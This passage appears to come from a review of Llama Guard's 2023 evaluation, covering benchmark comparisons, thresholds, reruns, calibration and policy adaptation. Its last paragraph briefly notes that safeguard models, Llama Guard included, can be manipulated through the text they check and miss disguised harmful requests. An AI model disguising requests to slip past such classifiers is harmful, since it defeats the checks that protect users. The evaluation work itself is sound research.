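Markov and colleagues had also found, in 2022, that each classifier did better on data from its own developer. On OpenAI's test data, their classifier beat Perspective at detecting hate, with an AUPRC of 0.797 against 0.691. On toxic comments from a dataset published by Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, Perspective scored 0.977 against 0.930, although OpenAI had used some of Jigsaw's data in training. Markov and colleagues found neither result surprising, and concluded that the taxonomy used in training should match the one used in testing.

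An experiment by Lin and colleagues gives an idea of how large the advantage can be. They trained copies of RoBERTa-base, a small language model, on different toxicity datasets and tested them all on ToxicChat. The copy trained on ToxicChat's own training half had an F1 of 72%. The best copy trained on a single other dataset reached 52%, and one trained on six other datasets combined reached 43%. The model was the same each time, so the differences came from the training data and its labels.

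Llama Guard's 0.945 on Meta's prompts is therefore good evidence that it learned Meta's policy, but weak evidence that it is a better classifier than OpenAI's. Its near tie on the OpenAI moderation dataset is more impressive, because that dataset was labelled under OpenAI's policy.

### Azure and GPT-4

Inan and colleagues also compared Llama Guard with Azure AI Content Safety and GPT-4, but only on Meta's test set. Azure rated the severity of each kind of harm as a whole number from 0 to 6, and GPT-4 answered a zero-shot prompt. They had no probabilities from either, so they did not compute an AUPRC for them. Their appendix instead compares all five classifiers by precision, recall and F1. *ShieldGemma* later computed an AUPRC for GPT-4 using the probability of its first token.

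| Classifier | Prompts: precision | Recall | F1 | Responses: precision | Recall | F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama Guard | 0.880 | 0.864 | 0.872 | 0.900 | 0.867 | 0.884 |
| GPT-4 | 0.717 | 0.947 | 0.816 | 0.813 | 0.788 | 0.801 |
| Azure | 0.788 | 0.515 | 0.623 | 0.749 | 0.564 | 0.644 |
| OpenAI | 0.874 | 0.250 | 0.389 | 0.874 | 0.329 | 0.478 |
| Perspective | 0.817 | 0.219 | 0.346 | 0.751 | 0.248 | 0.373 |

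GPT-4 came closest to Llama Guard, without any training on Meta's labels. It had the highest recall on prompts but raised more false alarms than Llama Guard. If the test quarter has the same mix as the whole dataset, it contains about 1,690 unsafe and 1,810 safe prompts. GPT-4 would then have missed about 90 unsafe prompts and wrongly flagged about 630 safe ones, while Llama Guard would have missed about 230 and wrongly flagged about 200. A developer who worries most about misses might therefore prefer GPT-4 for checking prompts. On responses, Llama Guard did better on both misses and false alarms.

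The low F1 scores of the three moderation services should be read with more caution. According to the appendix, Inan and colleagues set every threshold to 0.5. That suits Llama Guard, whose one-word verdict amounts to the same threshold, but it may not suit the services' scores. The forum thread *Category Scores from Moderation OpenAI API* quotes a warning from OpenAI's documentation that its scores "should not be interpreted as probabilities". OpenAI also returns its own yes-or-no verdict with the scores, so developers do not have to use 0.5.

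F1 depends heavily on the threshold here. A classifier that flags every prompt in Meta's test set has a recall of 1 and a precision of about 0.48, which gives an F1 of 0.65, higher than that of OpenAI, Perspective or Azure. Any of the three could have matched it with a low enough threshold. OpenAI had a precision of 0.874 but a recall of 0.250, so the threshold of 0.5 was probably too strict for this data. Its AUPRC of 0.764 is a fairer measure of how well it ranked the prompts.

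The default settings were not much better at catching harm, however. Lin and colleagues found that OpenAI's own verdicts flagged only 12% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat, and that Perspective flagged 3% at its recommended threshold of 0.7.

The paper describes Azure's threshold in two ways. According to the main text, Inan and colleagues tried thresholds from 1 to 6 and kept the one with the highest average precision on the dataset, which would give Azure a small advantage because they chose it using the test data. According to the appendix, they set every threshold to 0.5, which would flag any whole-number severity score of 1 or more. The two descriptions agree only if 1 was the best threshold.

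### Small categories and shared false alarms

The appendix also gives precision, recall and F1 for each category, and the recall values suggest that some categories had few test prompts. For weapons prompts, the five values are 0.943, 0.057, 0.657, 0.114 and 0.971. These match 33, 2, 23, 4 and 34 out of 35, so the test set probably had only 35 weapons prompts. The same reasoning gives about 25 self-harm prompts. One more miss would lower recall by about three percentage points for weapons and four for self-harm.

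GPT-4 had about as many false alarms in the self-harm and weapons categories as in the overall test, which makes its category scores look very poor. On self-harm prompts, its recall was perfect, but its precision was 0.039 and its F1 was 0.075. With 25 self-harm prompts, that precision means GPT-4 flagged about 640 prompts, about 615 of them wrongly. The weapons figures imply about 620 false alarms, compared with about 630 in the overall test. OpenAI and Azure show the same pattern, with about 60 and 230 false alarms each time.

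Inan and colleagues seem to have reused each competitor's overall verdicts in every category test, so a safe prompt that GPT-4 had flagged for any reason counted against it on self-harm, weapons and every other category. They ran Llama Guard separately for each test, with only the relevant category in its prompt. The 1-vs-benign method is therefore less generous to the competitors than it appears, and an F1 of 0.075 on self-harm does not mean that GPT-4 was bad at recognising it. They could have given GPT-4 a single-category prompt too, which would have made the comparison fairer.

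### Adapting Llama Guard to another policy

To test how well Llama Guard adapts to a new policy, Inan and colleagues ran it on the OpenAI moderation dataset with three versions of the Llama Guard prompt:

| Llama Guard prompt | AUPRC |
| --- | --- |
| Meta's own categories | 0.837 |
| OpenAI's categories, no examples | 0.847 |
| OpenAI's categories, with examples | 0.872 |
| OpenAI Moderation API, for comparison | 0.856 |

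Replacing Meta's categories with OpenAI's in the prompt raised Llama Guard's score by only 0.010, probably because most of what OpenAI considers unsafe is also unsafe under Meta's categories, or at least looks similar to content that is. The small gain is weak evidence that the model was following the new categories.

The examples helped more, and put Llama Guard ahead of OpenAI by 0.016, which is about the size of the standard error. This few-shot prompt included two to four examples for each category, some of them safe texts that were easy to mistake for unsafe ones. The paper does not state where the examples came from. If they came from the same dataset, they may have given the model information about that dataset's style and labels that a developer with a new policy would have to supply by hand.

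Inan and colleagues also ran 1-vs-all tests of whether Llama Guard could pick the right category under OpenAI's taxonomy, a stricter test than the overall verdict. Its scores were lower, which they attribute to mismatches between the taxonomies. For example, Llama Guard merges violence and hate into one category. Adding examples narrowed the gaps here as well.

Developers with labelled data can also fine-tune Llama Guard. Inan and colleagues trained it and plain Llama 2-7B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of ToxicChat's training data. With 20%, which is about 1,000 messages if they used the standard training half, Llama Guard did about as well as Llama 2-7B did with 100%. With equal amounts of data, Llama Guard did better. Both models started from the same base, so this is good evidence that some of what Llama Guard learned from Meta's training carries over to another policy.

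The comparison without any ToxicChat training is less informative. Inan and colleagues gave Llama 2-7B an AUPRC of zero because it produced only malformed answers, while Llama Guard scored 0.626. But even random scores would get an AUPRC of at least 0.07 on ToxicChat. They could have calculated Llama 2-7B's AUPRC without well-formed answers by comparing the probabilities it gave to "safe" and "unsafe" as its first word.

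## Have the reported results held up?

Outsiders can check only part of Meta's evaluation. Meta released Llama Guard's weights (the learned values of its parameters), and ToxicChat and the OpenAI moderation dataset are public, so anyone can rerun the model on them. But Meta does not appear to have released its training data, its test set or the examples in its few-shot prompt. *WildGuard* (Rao, Han and colleagues, 2024), which compared eleven moderation tools, lists Llama Guard's weights as open and its training data as closed. Without Meta's test set, outsiders cannot check the model's highest scores, the 0.945 and 0.953 it received on that set.

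Even the ToxicChat test is hard to repeat exactly. On Hugging Face, jaimebellver asked which prompt and preprocessing Meta had used for it. Two other users replied that they had the same problem, and nobody in the thread gave an answer.

### Reruns on the public datasets

At least two groups have rerun the original model on ToxicChat as a baseline for their own detectors. Xie, Fang and colleagues (2024) did so in *GradSafe*, and Hu, Piet and colleagues (2024) did so in *Toxicity Detection for Free*. The table compares their AUPRCs with Meta's.

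| Dataset | Measured by | Llama Guard | OpenAI Moderation API | Perspective API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | Inan and colleagues | 0.626 | 0.588 | 0.532 |
| ToxicChat | Xie and colleagues | 0.635 | 0.604 | 0.487 |
| ToxicChat | Hu and colleagues | 0.701 | 0.631 | – |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Inan and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.856 | 0.787 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | Hu and colleagues | 0.847 | 0.870 | – |

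Meta's numbers on the public datasets were accurate, and if anything a little low for ToxicChat. The 0.701 score may differ from the other two because Hu and colleagues used Llama Guard's default instructions, while Inan and colleagues inserted ToxicChat's own categories. The labels may also differ, since Xie and colleagues used an earlier release of ToxicChat. The OpenAI API's score also rose between the two reruns, which would fit a change in labels.

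Llama Guard beat the OpenAI API on ToxicChat all three times. That makes a calculation error at Meta unlikely, but luck is still possible because the reruns used the same collection of messages. Results on other data are mixed. On XSTest, which has 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones that sound unsafe, Xie and colleagues measured 0.889 for Llama Guard and 0.779 for OpenAI. On 7,019 messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another collection of real conversations with chatbots, Hu and colleagues measured 0.927 for Llama Guard and 0.976 for OpenAI. They think OpenAI did better because fewer of the messages were ambiguous, but they judged ambiguity by OpenAI's scores, so the explanation is partly circular.

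Xie and colleagues show how Llama Guard improves with fine-tuning on more of ToxicChat, but they took those results directly from Meta's paper rather than replicating them. Their work therefore adds no support for Meta's finding that Llama Guard needs only a fifth of the data that Llama 2-7B does.

### Llama Guard against GPT-4

On Meta's test set, Llama Guard had a higher F1 than GPT-4 for both prompts and responses. On other data, the order is reversed:

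| Data | Measured by | Llama Guard | GPT-4 | OpenAI Moderation API |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Meta's prompts | Inan and colleagues | 0.872 | 0.816 | 0.389 |
| ToxicChat prompts | Xie and colleagues | 0.517 | 0.604 | 0.246 |
| XSTest prompts | Xie and colleagues | 0.819 | 0.921 | 0.577 |
| Meta's responses | Inan and colleagues | 0.884 | 0.801 | 0.478 |
| Responses to XSTest prompts | Rao and colleagues | 0.820 | 0.913 | 0.466 |

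The tests used different versions of GPT-4 and different instructions. Rao and colleagues tried several prompts for GPT-4 and kept the best, which gave it an advantage. Xie and colleagues asked GPT-4 whether the message was safe, without giving it a policy, and it still scored higher than Llama Guard.

Llama Guard did poorly on ToxicChat partly because of its threshold. Its default verdicts had a precision of 0.744 but a recall of only 0.396, so a lower threshold might have raised its F1. Still, its lead over GPT-4 in Meta's paper seems to come from being tested on Meta's own data. Its lead over the OpenAI API's yes-or-no verdicts is more robust, since it appears in every row of the table.

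### What happens when unsafe messages are rare

A classifier can have a good AUPRC on a test set and still perform poorly in an application where almost every message is safe. The false-alarm rate, the share of safe messages wrongly flagged, is the important number there. Hu and colleagues argue that even a 5% rate would be unacceptable because it would affect so many ordinary users. They measured recall at several fixed false-alarm rates.

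With a false-alarm rate of 1%, Llama Guard caught 49.7% of the toxic messages in ToxicChat. That is about 180 of the 362 toxic messages in the test half, with about 47 false alarms, so precision was about 79%. But 7% of those messages were toxic. Suppose an application receives 100,000 messages a day and only 1,000 are unsafe. If the same rates apply, the results would be:

| False-alarm rate | Recall on ToxicChat | Unsafe messages caught | False alarms | Precision |
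| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 90.9% | 909 | 9,900 | 8% |
| 1% | 49.7% | 497 | 990 | 33% |
| 0.1% | 5.3% | 53 | 99 | 35% |

The developer can either accept thousands of false alarms a day or miss most of the harmful messages. AUPRC doesn't show this tradeoff because it averages precision across all thresholds and reflects the test set's share of unsafe messages, not the share in the developer's traffic.

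On LMSYS-Chat-1M, Llama Guard had a high AUPRC of 0.927, only 0.049 below that of OpenAI's classifier. But at a false-alarm rate of 0.1%, Llama Guard caught 7.3% of the toxic messages, while OpenAI's classifier caught 63.7%. OpenAI's classifier had no such advantage on ToxicChat, where it caught 6.1%.

The figures for a 0.1% false-alarm rate are fragile because ToxicChat's test half has 4,721 safe messages. That rate allows only four false alarms, so a few wrong labels could change the result. But wrong labels are probably not the whole explanation, because another detector caught far more at the same rate. Hu and colleagues' own detector, MULI, is based on how likely a chatbot is to start its reply with words such as "Sorry". It caught 42.5% of the toxic messages after training on ToxicChat, and 33.4% after training only on LMSYS-Chat-1M.

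### Confidence scores

Llama Guard's average calibration error on prompts, 28.5 points, was the worst of the six models that Liu and colleagues tested. The error varied widely between sets of prompts, and it was lowest on the two public datasets in Meta's paper:

| Prompts | Share unsafe | Llama Guard's error | Llama Guard 3's error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ToxicChat | 13% | 11.0 | 14.5 |
| OpenAI moderation dataset | 31% | 9.0 | 13.9 |
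| WildGuardMix | 44% | 28.6 | 20.5 |
| XSTest | 44% | 20.5 | 13.9 |
| Aegis | 65% | 29.6 | 33.4 |
| SimpleSafetyTests | 100% | 32.6 | 7.6 |
| HarmBench | 100% | 68.1 | 8.8 |

Llama Guard's error tends to rise with the share of unsafe prompts, which suggests that many of its confident mistakes are unsafe prompts it labeled safe. On HarmBench, where every prompt is unsafe, an error of 68.1 points probably means that it labeled at least two thirds of them safe. Some of those labels may be correct under Meta's guidelines, since HarmBench includes copyright violations and misinformation, which the guidelines' six categories do not cover.

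Liu and colleagues also tried to correct the scores without retraining the model. The method that worked best on Llama Guard's prompt scores, contextual calibration, measures the model's bias on an empty input and adjusts its other scores to compensate. It reduced the average error only from 28.5 to 25.8 points. Developers who want to treat the score as a probability would need a better correction, fitted to their own data.

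### Tests under other policies

In *Poly-Guard*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested the whole Llama Guard series on rules from specific fields. They extracted more than 1,000 rules from over 150 policy documents, such as codes of conduct and financial guidance. They then used language models to write messages that broke each rule and safe messages on the same subjects. The table gives F1 scores for four Llama Guard models and for IBM's Granite Guardian (3B), one of the strongest of the 19 systems tested.

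| Rules | Llama Guard | Llama Guard 2 | Llama Guard 3 (8B) | Llama Guard 4 | Granite Guardian (3B) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Social media messaging | 0.331 | 0.497 | 0.612 | 0.621 | 0.711 |
| EU AI Act | 0.130 | 0.478 | 0.370 | 0.053 | 0.679 |
| GDPR (EU data protection law) | 0.161 | 0.644 | 0.327 | 0.060 | 0.782 |
| Finance | 0.237 | 0.646 | 0.496 | 0.585 | 0.904 |
| Law | 0.118 | 0.622 | 0.442 | 0.566 | 0.802 |
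| Education | 0.152 | 0.447 | 0.286 | 0.335 | 0.800 |
| Code | 0.283 | 0.510 | 0.138 | 0.390 | 0.638 |
| Cybersecurity | 0.619 | 0.880 | 0.816 | 0.835 | 0.850 |

The original model's scores are low because it missed most of the violations. Its recall ranged from 6% on law to 47% on cybersecurity. About half of the messages are unsafe, so flagging every message would give an F1 of about 0.67, which the original model never reached.

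These scores are not a fair test of how well Llama Guard adapts, because Kang and colleagues kept each system's default configuration. Llama Guard was apparently using Meta's six categories while being scored against rules it had not been given. They also had a language model reword the harmful finance requests to sound beneficial, which made them harder to catch. The low scores mainly show that the default categories are a poor substitute for a field's own rules. Under the same conditions, the original Llama Guard beat OpenAI's newer moderation model in eleven of the twelve columns of results. The exception was GDPR, where OpenAI's model scored 0.169 and Llama Guard scored 0.161.

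Newer versions did not always score better. Llama Guard 2 did best of the four models in every row except social media, and Llama Guard 4 did worse than the original on both EU laws. Progress was steadier on the rules of Instagram, which Meta owns, where the average F1 over 23 categories rose from 0.294 for the original to 0.605 for Llama Guard 4. Most of the largest gains came in areas that the original taxonomy left out, such as misinformation (from 0.045 to 0.692). On hate speech, Llama Guard 4 scored slightly lower than Llama Guard 3.

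Kang and colleagues also found that the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama Guard 3 had a higher average F1 than the 8-billion one (0.485 against 0.423), and conclude that smaller models can be better. A simpler explanation is that the small model was close to guessing. On every set of rules, its recall was between 44% and 53% and its F1 between 0.46 and 0.52, while a coin toss would get about 50% on both.

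### Does it follow rewritten categories?

Meta's 1-vs-all tests are the best evidence that Llama Guard uses the list of categories in its prompt, since it scored far above chance in every category. But Meta had trained it on prompts with some categories left out, and the evidence that it follows new or rewritten rules is weaker.

Inan and colleagues raised AUPRC on the OpenAI moderation dataset by 0.010, to 0.847, by switching to OpenAI's categories. Hu and colleagues also got 0.847, but with the default instructions, which presumably list Meta's categories. The gain is therefore no larger than the difference between two research groups' setups. On ToxicChat, the default instructions scored higher than Meta's adapted prompt, although the labels may have differed. Neither rerun reports a result with few-shot examples, which gave Inan and colleagues a larger gain on the OpenAI dataset, to 0.872.

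Researchers disagree about whether Llama Guard supports user-defined categories. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, includes a table that marks every Llama Guard from the first to the fourth as lacking them. This is a table entry rather than a test result, and it contradicts the design that Inan and colleagues describe. It does fit the complaint by the Llama Guard 2 user on Hugging Face that custom categories gave poor results. *TRACE* lists some newer models as supporting user-defined categories, including OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard.

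A convincing test would have the model classify the same messages under two policies that require different verdicts, and count how often its verdict changes to match the policy. Neither Meta's tests on OpenAI's dataset nor the later reruns did this.

### The benchmarks and services today

Researchers still use both public datasets. *Robust and Efficient Guardrails with Latent Reasoning* (2026) includes them among its eight benchmarks, though it says the OpenAI dataset covers misinformation, which is not one of that dataset's eight categories. Kang and colleagues criticise both datasets for covering few fields and for having too few safe messages that are difficult to classify. They add that GuardBench, a 2024 benchmark that combines existing datasets, inherits the weaknesses of its sources.

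Llama Guard's ToxicChat score stopped being competitive within months. GradSafe, a detector that Xie and colleagues built from the chat version of Llama 2-7B without fine-tuning, reached an AUPRC of 0.755. MULI reached 0.913 after training on ToxicChat and 0.796 after training on LMSYS-Chat-1M. Scores on the OpenAI moderation dataset improved much less. MULI's best AUPRC there was 0.875, compared with the 0.872 that Meta reported for few-shot Llama Guard.

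The services that Meta used for comparison have changed more than the datasets. Kang and colleagues tested both OpenAI's older text-only model and its newer multimodal one, and F1 on cybersecurity rose from 0.008 with the older model to 0.591 with the newer. A new test of OpenAI's current model therefore cannot confirm or refute the 2023 scores. The Perspective API is about to close. Llama Guard's weights, by contrast, are downloadable, so researchers with a copy can keep testing the same model.

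### The limits Meta acknowledged

Inan and colleagues warned of several weaknesses. They did not guarantee adequate performance in languages other than English, because all of the fine-tuning data and most of Llama 2's original training data were in English. The independent tests described here provide little evidence on this because they also mostly use English.

Meta's researchers also did not claim that Llama Guard covered their own policy perfectly, and later results support that caution. SimpleSafetyTests has 100 harmful prompts, most of which fall under Meta's categories, on subjects such as suicide, violence, illegal goods and fraud. Llama Guard's calibration error of 32.6 points on this test suggests that it missed about a third of the prompts.

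Llama Guard can also misjudge a message if understanding it requires facts that were not in its training data. Its weights have not changed since 2023, so it is likely to make mistakes about slang, drugs or scams that appeared later.

Inan and colleagues warned that people might manipulate Llama Guard through the text it checks. Rao and colleagues found that open safeguard models, including Llama Guard, were much worse at recognising harmful requests when users disguised them.
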